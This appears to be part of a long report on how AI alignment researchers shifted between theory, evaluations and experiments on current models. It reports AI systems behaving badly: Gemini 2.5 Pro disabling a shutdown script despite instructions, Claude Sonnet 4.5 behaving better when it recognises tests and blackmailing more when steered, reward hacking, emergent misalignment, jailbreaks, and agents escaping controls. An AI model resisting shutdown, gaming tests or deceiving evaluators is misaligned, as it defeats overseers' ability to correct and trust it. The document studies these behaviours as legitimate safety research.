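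In November 2024 he wrote that, as far as he knew, everyone else who had worked on tiling had stopped. He thought timelines were part of the reason. He conceded that tiling results were a long way from giving engineers any advice that wasn't already obvious. But he still thought more people should work on the problem, and since many of the results and ideas were unpublished, he set out to teach them to newcomers.

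### Papers and funding in 2025 and 2026

Demski was still unfunded when he advertised for collaborators. He led four through AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme, from January to April 2025. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became co-authors of *Understanding Trust*, a paper he had drafted in 2024 for the ILIAD conference. Its theorems assume that self-modifying actions form a separate class and that the agent knows their effects with certainty.

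A second paper, *Communication & Trust*, relaxes this assumption by giving every action some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. The agents follow updateless decision theory, meaning they keep to the policy that looked best before they made any observations. Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) trace the paper to a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, where Garrabrant became excited about improving the theorems by letting instances of an agent communicate. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski (2026) called the second paper an incremental improvement.

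He also reported that during 2025 he had obtained grants and donations to pay for his research that year and in 2026, but he did not name the donors or the amounts. The money was for the same line of work that MIRI had stopped supporting, and it came after he had gone at least four months without funding. In January 2026 he opened his page on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, to donations for 2027.

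By then Abram Demski was a mentor at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. His MATS profile for applicants lists his employer as AFFINE, a small organization. On Manifund, AFFINE says its purpose is to keep alignment's "pre-paradigmatic frontier alive", meaning work on questions that have no agreed framework yet. According to Manifund's *AFFINE Event-Prep*, its organizers held a seminar in the Czech Republic for thirty fellows, with Demski among the mentors. They then asked for enough money to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months while they prepared another.

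Less is public about Garrabrant's work and funding since he left MIRI. *Factored space models* (2024) builds on his earlier work on finite factored sets, a mathematical alternative to the usual diagrams of cause and effect. The paper concerns causal relations between levels of description, such as those between the pixels of an image and the objects in it.

Demski has done some work on current language models, which he calls "guessing ahead." If the theory of trust succeeds, it should eventually yield advice for engineers, so he tries to guess that advice now and turn it into experiments on systems like today's. He wrote up some of these ideas in January 2026 and soon found someone interested in testing them. This work remains secondary to his main research, and he considers it more speculative.

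Demski gave no date for AGI in any of these accounts, so it is unclear whether he stayed despite a short forecast or because he had a longer one. His case shows that a theorist could continue after an institution gave up on the field. Wentworth's case is stronger evidence about forecasts because he published his.

### Natural abstraction

In his January 2026 update, Demski hoped researchers might soon be able to define agency and alignment in mathematics that still works when an agent's basic picture of the world changes. Most of this hope came from a new theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat. Demski had earlier hoped to improve Eisenstat's limited tiling result for logical induction. Wentworth and Lorell had already been working on concepts for several years, under the name "natural abstraction". They ask which features of an environment will become concepts in almost any mind that learns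 from it, whether evolution or training produced that mind.

Their standard example is a box of gas. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. If the uncertainty grew tenfold per collision, an error of one part in a trillion would ruin a prediction after twelve collisions, and a molecule of air collides billions of times a second. After a short time, an observer can use only the quantities that stay fixed: the total energy, the number of particles and the volume of the box. The best remaining prediction is the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability density of a molecule's velocity *v* is proportional to exp(−*mv*²/2*kT*), where *m* is the molecule's mass, *k* is a constant of nature and *T* is the temperature, which depends on the energy per particle. A superintelligence or an alien could do no better, because the limit comes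 from the gas itself.

Wentworth and Lorell's main result so far, natural latents, generalizes the example. Take two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, and a summary Λ. The summary is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately. An observer must be able to work out Λ from either part alone, and the parts must be independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

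Either half of the box is enough to find the gas's temperature, and anyone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one half by studying the molecules in the other. The two conditions together guarantee that Λ contains all the information that has spread through the system.

### Why they think it a bottleneck

Wentworth's plan is for researchers to first understand abstraction and agency well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably. They would then find a concept that describes what people want and edit the AI so that its planning aims at that, a step he calls "retargeting the search". He doesn't expect events to follow this path exactly. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth (2023) explained that he looks for problems that hold up many different plans, since these are also likely to hold up the plan nobody has thought of yet.

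Wentworth thinks abstraction is an obstacle for mechanistic interpretability. From the jumble of meanings in a single neuron, he concludes that researchers picked the neuron because it was easy to measure, and that a theory of natural abstraction would show them the right unit. Many others take the jumble as a sign that networks are irreducibly messy. He finds the same obstacle in tiling, where a theorist defining an agent that makes copies of itself must say what counts as a copy of a thing. He estimates that this is about 80 percent of the difficulty.

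He uses an analogy to answer the objection that engineers usually manage by trial and error. Someone who wanted to build a mile-high tower in 1600 would have succeeded soonest by studying materials and the mathematics of structures, and would have wasted time putting up a series of slightly taller buildings. Trial and error also fails when nobody notices the fault, and he expects the most dangerous faults in AI to go unnoticed. The analogy supports having some theory, but it doesn't show whether natural abstraction is the right one or whether two people can finish it in time.

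### The plans of 2023, 2024 and 2025

At the end of 2023, Wentworth and Lorell were testing their theory on an image-generating network. They hoped to turn the result into a simple product, because paying users would soon show whether the theory worked. They then spent three to four months on an image editor meant to let people change natural features of a picture, for example by moving one person's head. The editor worked badly, and they learned so little from the failure that Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake". They also spent several weeks simulating fluids, which had produced nothing notable by the end of 2024.

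Wentworth became gloomier that year for another reason. He had expected alignment researchers to agree on shared foundations and then progress much faster, but he largely gave up that hope. He put the chance of a good outcome below 50 percent. That left more of the work to him and Lorell, and they estimated they needed to become three to four times as productive to be roughly on track. He thought this was possible, since working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive.

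Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, wrote that natural latents were still the only rigorous result on the core problem, and that he and Lorell were looking for the next one through two approaches. One starts from physical systems, and its open questions include how to derive high-level laws, such as those of gases or circuits, from low-level detail. The other starts from trained networks and looks for general rules about how patterns in the data end up inside them. Wentworth considered the second approach much less developed. He no longer mentioned a product, so the outside check he had wanted in 2023 and 2024 was still missing.

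The pair did gain a full-time colleague. In January 2026 a former manager of MIRI's communications team began to study natural abstraction with Wentworth. This person had grown the team and then helped with the launch of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They made the change for personal reasons, as there was too little to do after the launch and mathematical problems suited them better than public communication. Wentworth had never written down much of his thinking, so he had to explain it, and a few hours of explanation gave the new colleague about a week's worth of material to study.

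### Their forecasts and their reason for staying

In 2023, Wentworth wrote that timelines "just aren't that relevant" until they fall to around 18 to 24 months. He would allow that much time for assembling the best available alignment method from whatever people understood by then. He expected the job to take less than a year and added a margin for delays. Until timelines were that short, he would spend as much time as possible on the basic confusions.

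A year later he made two forecasts, depending on whether reasoning models such as o1 and o3, perhaps with a better base model, would reach "criticality", the ability to improve themselves autonomously across a broad range of skills. His median guess was that they would not and that the excitement was overblown. In that case he thought criticality was about ten years away and another AI winter, a collapse of interest and investment, was likely within a year or so. If the excitement was justified, he expected criticality in two to three years.

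No AI winter followed, and the time horizons METR measured kept lengthening into 2026. This counts against the ten-year branch but does not refute it. On the shorter branch, criticality would arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. That was 12 to 24 months away at the time of the 2025 plan, within the threshold Wentworth had set in 2023. Yet he did not announce a change of strategy or update the forecast. A reader asked him how his timelines had moved and suggested that five years was still plausible. Wentworth now wrote that he and Lorell mostly planned to stay with foundations "until very late in the game", a looser commitment than a number of months.

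He gave a reason for staying with theory that applies even if the short forecast is right. With only two or three years left, people would have to hand much of the alignment research to AI systems. Progress would then depend mainly on how well people could tell real advances from "slop", plausible output of no value. In 2023 he had illustrated this with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. A better expert would not help this client much, because the client doesn't understand what to ask for and couldn't recognize a good answer. He therefore expected effort spent on improving people's understanding, even slightly, to be worth more than the same effort spent on anything else.

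A commenter on tiling research similarly complained that AI models were worse than useless for such work because they produced good-looking answers at the expense of correctness. Proof-checking software can catch an invented proof, but it can't be used to check whether a valid theorem captures what people mean by trust or safety. Wentworth's argument is strongest on such questions.

But the argument supports any work that makes people better judges of alignment research, and researchers who study deception in current models could use it just as well. Jurkovic also expected AI to take over the research, but he prioritized delegating it safely. To justify his own choice, Wentworth also needs his claim that most alignment plans get stuck on abstraction.

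### Readers' objections

One reader of the 2025 plan thanked Wentworth for the update but told him that his progress fell well short of his own estimate of what was needed. The reader could not see that he and Lorell had become three to four times as productive, as they would have to be to be on track. The reader blamed their method, comparing them to the philosophers whom Francis Bacon criticized for leaping from a few examples to the most general principles. To the reader, natural latents seemed to lump together things as different as one particular tree and the category of trees. The reader had not followed the work closely since summer 2024, and invited Wentworth to point to concrete evidence that it would help direct an AI.

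Another commenter agreed and doubted that a single theory of concepts was possible, comparing the search for a formula for good concepts to the search for a formula for a strong economy. The commenter guessed that at least 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts as Wentworth and Lorell. The first reader thought this estimate far too harsh and ranked Wentworth third among writers on the philosophy of alignment. Neither Wentworth nor Lorell appears to have answered the criticism in the discussion.

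Some readers doubted that the gas example extends to the concepts that matter most. Temperature is a natural concept for any observer because collisions destroy all other information about the gas. Nothing similar seems to force an AI to form the human concepts of love or humour, which may depend on how human minds are built. Some scientific concepts may also owe their form to human limits. When Wentworth asked why engineers and scientists describe so many systems with diagrams of boxes and connecting lines, a reader answered that people can follow only a few interactions at once. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not at −96°C, because it would need a vast number of arrows.

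The commenters also argued about the last step of the plan, in which researchers edit an AI's goal. One asked what it would take to edit a person so that they kept working on a chosen problem in number theory through 50 years alone on an island. To solve the problem, the person must be free to ask what is worth thinking about, and eventually they will ask why they are working on it at all. Another commenter was more hopeful, because people can plan for goals they don't share almost as well as for their own, which suggests that planning and goals are partly separate. The first accepted this for a ten-minute task but doubted it for 50 years. If that doubt is right, researchers with a complete theory of abstraction might be able to read an AI's concepts but not give it lasting new goals.

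## Moves to evaluations and to experiments on current models

Other researchers turned from theory, or from research meant for distant systems, to testing and experimenting on models that companies already had. Many did so in 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The release seems to explain only part of the shift, because the best-known evaluation group was already hiring that July, and the researchers who moved gave several reasons besides shorter timelines.

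### Evaluations at the Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to work on alignment theory. According to *What is the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s research agenda?*, one of its main problems was finding a method that makes an AI system honestly report what it knows. Suppose an AI system guards a building, and a thief tapes a photograph of an empty room over the camera. The system may know the picture is false and still report that all is well, because its training rewarded reports that matched what the owner would conclude from the picture. ARC wanted a method that would work even on systems much smarter than the people supervising them.

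In 2022 ARC also took on a very different project under Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and had studied ways of supervising AI at OpenAI. In November 2021 she had posted a proposal for measuring the alignment of current models. *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)* (Barnes, 2022), posted on 19 July, advertised for three to ten contractors at $50 an hour to join three or four people already testing language models. The contractors would play the outside world in a text game in which a model tried to earn money and copy itself. They would look for steps that a model needed to gain power but could not manage, then try to prove themselves wrong by finding a way around the step or a prompt that got the model through it.

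Barnes reported to Christiano, but her team worked mostly apart from the rest of ARC, so he had added a project without giving up theory. In *Evaluations project ARC is hiring a researcher and a webdev*, published that September, the team said it wanted to learn what dangerous misalignment would look like and how far away it was. It also wanted measurements that AI companies could base promises on. For example, a company might promise to stop training larger models once one reached a certain level of capability, and to resume only after meeting a certain standard of alignment.

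ChatGPT therefore cannot explain why the evaluations work began. Shorter timelines might, since Metaculus forecasts were already falling by then, but the team's own argument did not depend on AGI arriving by a particular year. The team, which became known as ARC Evals, wrote on its early website that AI could change the world quickly and that nobody could easily predict when or how. It concluded that people should keep checking for danger, because waiting to see might leave too little time to respond. Anyone unsure when AGI will arrive could accept that argument, including someone whose median forecast is decades away. The public interest that followed ChatGPT may have helped the team grow. In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published a $1.4 million grant to the team (Future of Life Institute's *Alignment Research Center* (2023)).

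### What the tests found and who used them

The team focused on autonomous replication, a model's ability to keep running on a rented server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to run more copies of itself. Researchers connected a model to a program that repeatedly prompted it for its next action, and let it run code and control a web browser. They gave it a task such as installing another language model on a server. If an action was safe and legal, they carried it out. If the model wrote an email to a stranger, a researcher intercepted it and replied in the stranger's place. When the model got stuck, they tried small changes to its instructions.

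Even the most capable public models failed at fairly basic steps. ARC Evals warned that these failures were only weak reassurance, because it had not yet given the models extra training to correct their weaknesses. It said it had not yet completed any evaluation it considered authoritative.

In a July 2024 interview, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), Barnes explained why evaluations are hard to design. Her team starts from a story of how a catastrophe might happen, works out what an AI system would have to do in it, and turns those activities into repeatable tasks. Each step loses some realism. A model can't hire real criminals in a test, and a task that takes weeks costs too much to repeat. Human results can also mislead. One Anthropic engineer scored zero on a task because they spent all the available time on an ambitious solution that failed.

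The testers also could not be sure they had seen a model's full ability. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, Barnes's team forecast how often the public would find abilities the testers had missed. The public found fewer than the team expected. Barnes still would not rule out that some untried technique would let GPT-4 do far more than anyone thought.

OpenAI and Anthropic let Barnes's team test GPT-4 and Claude. The team later claimed in a METR job advertisement, *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*, that its work had led people to take it for granted that developers should test for autonomous replication, and that AI companies had pledged to do so. An employer trying to attract staff may overstate its own influence, but companies did adopt the general idea. MIRI reported that 16 of them committed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, including thresholds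 at which a risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. Barnes's team had proposed commitments of this kind 20 months earlier.

In December 2023 the team left ARC and became METR. Barnes said in an interview (The Transcript Desk, *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*) that part of the motivation for the time-horizon measurements was that people could not agree on what current models could do, let alone future ones. Many forecasters came to rely on these measurements, so evaluations were one cause of the shorter forecasts as well as a possible response to them. This makes it harder to say which came first for researchers who joined METR later.

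Christiano moved further from theory in 2024, when he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that studied and tested advanced models. The previous autumn, he had published his thoughts on AI regulation and on companies' safety commitments. The appointment put a leading alignment theorist in a position to advise the government on such tests, but it is poor evidence about timelines, because the institute was new and someone with a twenty-year forecast could also have thought the post worth taking. ARC continued its theoretical work after METR left. For over a year it had supported both that work and a faster kind of research, whereas MIRI ended its support for agent foundations.

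### Lawrence Chan

Lawrence Chan's *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years* gives a much fuller account of why his views changed, comparing his opinions at the start of his doctorate in autumn 2018 with those he held in about spring 2024. In 2018 he largely shared MIRI's picture of AGI. He was impressed by AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players by searching through possible moves, and he expected later systems to plan similarly. He thought people would need many "key insights" about intelligence before they could build AGI, and his median date for it would have been between 2050 and 2060.

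He also expected a fast takeoff, in which AI would go very quickly from modest usefulness to overwhelming human control. He would have put the chance of the economy doubling over four years, a sign of a slower transition, below 30 percent. By 2024 he expected a slower takeoff, but he also thought AI would probably reach human level by 2035. Both changes follow from the view that AGI requires fewer new insights. If AGI depends on many discoveries, it is a long way off and may come suddenly when someone makes the last one. If companies can get there mostly by training larger models, it is closer, but the models will improve in steps that everyone can see.

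A gradual path also makes experiments more attractive, because if dangerous systems will be improved versions of today's, today's failures are worth studying. Chan had begun with value learning, which aims to have machines infer what people want from their behaviour, and came to think that most of his work on it had been "basically useless". He had also hoped for help from academic machine learning theory, but now thought it too unlikely to arrive "in time". His timelines clearly contributed to that judgement, but so did the theory's record. Its mathematical guarantees had turned out too weak to be useful for real networks, and researchers had learned much more from experiments.

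The change began well before ChatGPT. Seeing GPT-2 in 2019 convinced Lawrence Chan that larger models would keep improving. He then worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does alignment experiments, on interpretability and on training models to withstand inputs designed to make them fail. He joined ARC Evals in January 2023, according to MATS's *Lawrence Chan*.

In September 2023, *What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals* (Chan, 2023) listed nine other projects that Chan would take up if he were not busy with safety standards. About six weeks later he left for one of them, an ambitious form of mechanistic interpretability that aimed at rigorous explanations of networks. This was slower research, and he moved to it in the year after ChatGPT, when many of his colleagues were moving away from it. He returned to METR in August 2024, and that December he called leaving a mistake in hindsight,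 though a reasonable choice at the time. He gave two reasons, neither of which had much to do with when AGI will arrive: he thought his interpretability ideas had not been very good and that he had underestimated what he could do with METR's resources.

In the same month, Chan wrote that the wider field had moved substantially towards experiments in two years, and that the pace of AI was the largest cause. Part of this was that people had held longer timelines in 2022. But by late 2024 researchers could also test many questions that they could only discuss conceptually in 2022. For example, researchers interested in whether models deceive their users now had models capable of it. This would have drawn people to experiments even if forecasts had not changed. Chan also mentioned hiring. Anthropic had become the central employer for safety researchers, and junior applicants knew that it wanted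 people who could produce machine learning results quickly.

By November 2026 Chan had left METR again. His LawrenceC profile lists his employer as Cal OES, California's Office of Emergency Services. The state's AI law requires developers to report incidents to this office and lets members of the public report catastrophic risks to it (CalMatters, 2025). The law covers only companies with $500 million in annual revenue. The office shares the reports with the legislature and the governor, but the public can't obtain them through records requests. Evaluations predict what a model might do and incident reports describe what one did, so officials can check each against the other if they have staff who understand both.

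### The case against evaluations

In 2018 Chan thought behavioural tests would be basically useless for AGI. A good argument for that view is that a system capable enough to be dangerous may also be able to recognize a test and behave well until it is over. By 2024 he thought tests for dangerous capabilities could be an important governance tool, which is a more modest claim than saying they can show a system is safe.

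The main objection to having alignment researchers work on evaluations is that evaluations measure a danger but leave others to remove it. If the people best able to work on the problem spend their time measuring it, they may document a catastrophe without preventing it. *What’s the deal with evals* complains that funders seem especially keen on evaluations and examines the usual argument for them, that good measurements would persuade policymakers to take warning signs seriously. The post calls this argument coherent but doubts its premise, because careful measurements may not win a public debate against impressions and slogans.

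Barnes answers that nobody can apply a safety rule without a way of telling when it applies. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, she says someone should check whether a potentially very dangerous system is safe before it gets access to the internet. ARC Evals adds that safety standards could encourage alignment research, because a company that had to show its models were aligned would have a commercial reason to fund it.

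This answer depends on companies keeping their promises and on tests that did not yet exist. A rule that ties further training to alignment needs a measure of alignment as well as one of capability. The team had planned in September 2022 to develop both. In July 2024 Barnes said that METR still worked mostly on capabilities, and that tests of alignment might become more important later. Until someone can measure alignment, a company that crosses a capability threshold has no agreed way to show that it may continue training. The objection therefore applies most strongly to researchers who might otherwise have worked on measuring alignment, and least to those who would otherwise have worked on a theory they had already lost confidence in.

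### Planning on less time than expected

On 14 April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research published a plan for the rest of his career. The plan, *A freshman year during the AI midgame* (Buck, 2023), describes three phases named after those of a chess game. In the early game, which he said had ended within the previous year, AI was not a mainstream interest. In the midgame, AI is a mainstream interest but AGI is not imminent, and alignment work is largely practice for later. The endgame begins when AI companies see themselves as building models that will soon transform the world and could take it over.

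For planning, he assumed the midgame would last another four years, until about April 2027, which was shorter than his median estimate. He assumed the endgame would then last three years, until about April 2030, which was roughly how long he expected it to last.

Shlegeris did not explain why he chose a figure below his own median. One possible reason is that running out of time is worse than finishing early. A researcher who finishes before the midgame ends can usually find something else to do, but one who runs out of time may reach the most dangerous period with half-finished research and no contacts at the companies that need it. Someone who plans to finish at the median has a 50 percent chance of running out of time.

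How much earlier to aim depends on how much value the extra time would add. Suppose the midgame has a median length of six years and the same chance of ending in each year it reaches. The chance that it lasts at least *t* years is then 2^(−*t*/6), which is 63 percent for four years and 50 percent for six. Suppose also that an unfinished project is worthless. If a finished project's value grows as the square root of the time spent, so that four times the work doubles the value, the best project length is about 4.3 years. If its value grows in direct proportion to the time, the best length is about 8.7 years, well beyond the median. Planning a shorter project therefore makes sense for research that yields most of its value early. It can be a mistake for a theory that is useful only when nearly complete, such as the ones Demski and Wentworth are working on.

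Shlegeris didn't want a short planning horizon to make him rush. He had felt exhausted and hurried for much of the previous year and thought this had probably made him less productive. He compared himself to a student starting a four-year degree, for whom each month is about 2 percent of the total. He considered calling himself a second-year student, but thought it was less reasonable to assume he had three years left than four. He planned to put about 70 percent of his effort into midgame research, 20 percent into learning things with no immediate use, and a little into preparing for the endgame.

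He thought it might be too late in the endgame to look for fundamentally new alignment techniques. He expected either to join an AI company or to work much more closely with several, and he was unsure whether Redwood should still exist at that point. He wanted to make himself useful by becoming an expert on a narrow problem the companies would face then. For example, if people could check only one in a thousand of an AI system's decisions, someone would need to know which one to check.

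One reader objected that the phases described what people believed about AI rather than what AI could do, and that people might be wrong in either direction. Buck replied that he cared about reality but expected beliefs to follow it fairly well.

About two years into the plan, a colleague of Shlegeris's at Redwood compared it with what had happened so far, in a comment on *A freshman year during the AI midgame*. The colleague felt that the field was perhaps a little less far along than the plan supposed, more like the second year of the degree than the third. But the colleague's median for AI that was clearly transformative, or nearly so, was now only about four years away, partly because time had passed and partly because timelines had shortened. Redwood had by then moved from open-ended research towards making simple safeguards work well on the models companies were likely to have. It was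 also dealing with AI companies much more, mostly to advise on policy and propose research, and seldom to help implement its ideas. Shlegeris had expected to make both changes when the endgame came, but Redwood made them about two years before he expected it to begin.

The assumption of four years has held up well so far. During 2026, AI agents escaped their developers' controls, heads of AI companies called for a possible slowdown, and METR concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The endgame, as Shlegeris defined it, had arguably begun by that autumn, some months before his planned date. If so, he was right to plan on less time than he expected. But one outcome can't show that his rule was good, and nobody can yet check the three years he allowed for the endgame.

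### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a small research group, also moved further into experiments on current models, but it gave no forecast as a reason. It works to prevent s-risks, or risks of suffering on a vast scale, and has mainly studied how to avoid conflict between powerful AI systems. In its review of 2025, the group says it narrowed its experimental research to the personas of language models and its conceptual research to "safe Pareto improvements".

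A persona is the character a model adopts when it answers, with its own manner and apparent motives. Researchers at the center helped discover emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, made it malicious on unrelated subjects. It was as though the model had learned a villain's persona from bad code alone. The center's researchers later found the same effect after training on examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating on its task. In another case, the effect appeared even though the training examples contained no misaligned behaviour.

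They also led work on a simple remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, researchers add an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour. The model learns to connect the behaviour with the instruction and is less likely to behave that way in general, so the behaviour appears less often when people later use the model without the instruction.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however the bargaining turns out. For example, two companies might have AI systems negotiate over $100 million. If each system insists on $60 million, the talks fail and the companies sabotage each other, which costs each of them $50 million. Before the talks, the companies could agree that the systems will negotiate exactly as they would have anyway, but that failure will lead to a lawsuit costing each company $10 million instead of to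 sabotage. This agreement changes nothing if the talks succeed and saves each company $40 million if they fail. Each company can know that the agreement won't hurt it without predicting the other's demands.

Keeping the negotiation the same is the hard part, because a system that predicts less harm from failure than before may demand more. The center has studied when AI systems would fail to adopt such arrangements on their own, and when promoting them could backfire.

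The group said it was interested in personas because a malicious AI system might cause suffering deliberately, and because personas help predict how training in one area affects a model's behaviour in others. Other circumstances also changed that year. Its executive director stepped down in January 2025, one of his two successors left in August, and the emergent misalignment research had meanwhile attracted wide interest. A group can find a promising new line of research under any forecast, so this case adds little to the evidence that shorter timelines changed what people worked on.

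Results from experiments on current models can reach AI companies quickly. According to the center, OpenAI and Anthropic both did follow-up research on emergent misalignment, and Anthropic found that inoculation prompting could prevent reward hacking and the wider misalignment that came from it. The center's conceptual work was further from use. The center had begun to draft policies on safe Pareto improvements for AI companies and planned to turn them into practical requests during 2026.

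## Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives up full reverse-engineering

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that over the previous year it had given up its hope of explaining nearly everything that happens inside a neural network and had turned to narrower safety problems that it could test on current models. The team was already experimenting on language models, so its aim changed more than its subject. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the announcement, is useful for judging the effect of forecasts because it sets out which parts of the team's argument depend on when AGI arrives.

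### The old goal

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer changes in turn. Researchers with access to the model can read every number but don't know what most of them mean. A full reverse-engineering would identify the concepts that the activations represent and explain how each layer computes new activations, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program.

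Single neurons, with their many unrelated meanings, are poor units for this work. A model seems to store a concept as a direction, a particular pattern across many neurons, and it can fit in far more directions than it has neurons as long as few are active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to recover these directions. In a common version, it turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of features *f*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

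*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the *W*s and *b*s to minimize ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*Σ*fᵢ*. The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation, the second penalizes the use of many features, and *λ* sets the balance between them. An activation of 3,000 numbers might become 50 active features out of 30,000. If the method worked perfectly, each feature would represent something a person could name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an intention to refuse a request. Researchers could then read any activation as a short list of concepts and study how the list at one layer produced the list at the next.

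The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, following Anthropic's 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*. It found designs that rebuilt activations more accurately with the same number of active features, but nobody knew how accurate the reconstruction needed to be. What an autoencoder failed to rebuild might be unimportant detail or the only sign that the model was lying. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he had learned little in the first half of 2024.

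### Testing sparse autoencoders on a real task

The team then asked whether sparse autoencoders could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team reported testing two ways to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. The simpler method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results to get a score. The other was a probe that used only a few autoencoder features. The team expected the second probe to work better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe with thousands of weights can learn accidental patterns in its training data, and one built from a few meaningful concepts should be less prone to this.

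Smith and colleagues trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test set included jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. These jailbreaks were of kinds that were not in the training data. The test set also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one for synonyms of the main words in a dangerous question.

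The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe with one autoencoder feature could not fit its training data. One with about 20 features did well on requests like those in training but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained linear probes on the activations as rebuilt by the autoencoders. These did worse than probes on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoders had discarded information about harmful intent.

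The autoencoders did help in one way. Their features revealed that the harmful and harmless training prompts had different formatting, such as brackets at the end, and the researchers removed these differences before running the comparison. This may have helped the linear probe, which could otherwise have learned to rely on the brackets. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, including Nanda, found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simple methods could also expose such flaws. They tested probes in conditions that make concepts hard to detect, and autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets but gave no consistent advantage. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they called these results substantially more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier.

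Sparse autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Two trainees supervised by the team, who were studying why models invent facts, found features that seemed to show whether a model had any information about a named person or thing. Changing these features could make the model invent an answer to a question it would otherwise have declined, or decline a question it could have answered. Nanda concluded that autoencoders are good for suggesting explanations of puzzling behaviour, but that simpler tools are better for detecting or changing a concept researchers can already name.

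The team lowered the priority of autoencoder research. Smith and colleagues cited their own poor results and similar failures elsewhere in attempts to steer models or make them forget dangerous knowledge. They thought the field had probably invested too much in the technique, and their argument did not depend on when AGI would arrive.

### The new method

The team now starts with a goal that would help make AGI safe, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when people test them. Nobody can measure progress on future models directly, so the team looks for a proxy task that it can measure on a current model. For the testing example, the team might take a model that already behaves better when tested and try to suppress the difference. The team considers a proxy task good if success would convince the researchers that they were closer to the goal.

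The team first tries the methods that take the least effort, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a linear probe, and develops a new technique only if these fail. This departs from usual mechanistic interpretability because some of the methods don't involve studying the network's internals. The team accepts that the old name no longer fits its work but isn't much concerned about that.

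Researchers can also start from curiosity, as long as they choose a setting that resembles future systems in some important way. They aim to see signs of success within two weeks and drop the project if there are none. Anyone who wants to continue without a proxy task should set another time limit and extend only once.

For example, two trainees compared a reasoning model with the ordinary model it was trained from. The largest differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", in which the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. The trainees guessed that the ordinary model could already do this but didn't do it at the right times. To test this, they had the ordinary model write the answers and used the reasoning model mainly to determine when it should go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The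 trainees found this proxy task after exploring, which the team allows.

In a companion post, Google DeepMind said it prefers goals that don't require a complete explanation of a model. For example, if a model puts a security flaw into important monitoring code, its developers need to know whether it was scheming or confused. Investigators can find out by gathering evidence about that one act. To prove a model aligned, they would have to rule out deception everywhere in the model, including in the parts they don't understand.

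### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, its alignment tests unexpectedly found a misalignment rate of 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and when it recognized one it chose the most ethical action. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey recorded its activations on two prompts, one placing it in a test and one in a conversation with a real user. They subtracted one set from the other to find a direction *v* for awareness of testing. As the model ran, they removed some of that direction from each activation *h*:

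*v* = *h*(test) − *h*(real user)

*h*′ = *h* − *c*·*v*

Researchers call this change steering, and the number *c* sets its strength. Steering only partly suppressed the awareness, but the misalignment rate rose to about 8 percent. Autoencoders did no better than this single pair of prompts, although in 2024 the DeepMind team would have expected them to make steering easier.

The 8 percent doesn't measure how Claude behaves with real users. If the direction also contains something related to bad behaviour, removing it could have caused some of the misconduct that the researchers thought they had uncovered. The team doubts that this happened but says researchers should check for it. It also considers current alignment tests very artificial. Even so, the experiment showed that Anthropic could not take the 0 percent at face value.

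This example supports simple methods better than it supports choosing a proxy task first. Lindsey's group began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that the model then blackmailed people more often. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. The DeepMind team acknowledges this, and thinks the members of his group can explore freely because they have excellent judgement and early access to new models that few others have studied.

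The other example is the team's own investigation of why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down, a behaviour researchers had already reported in AI models. Gemini had to solve a series of maths problems on a computer that would shut down before Gemini finished, but it could disable the shutdown script. It sometimes did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

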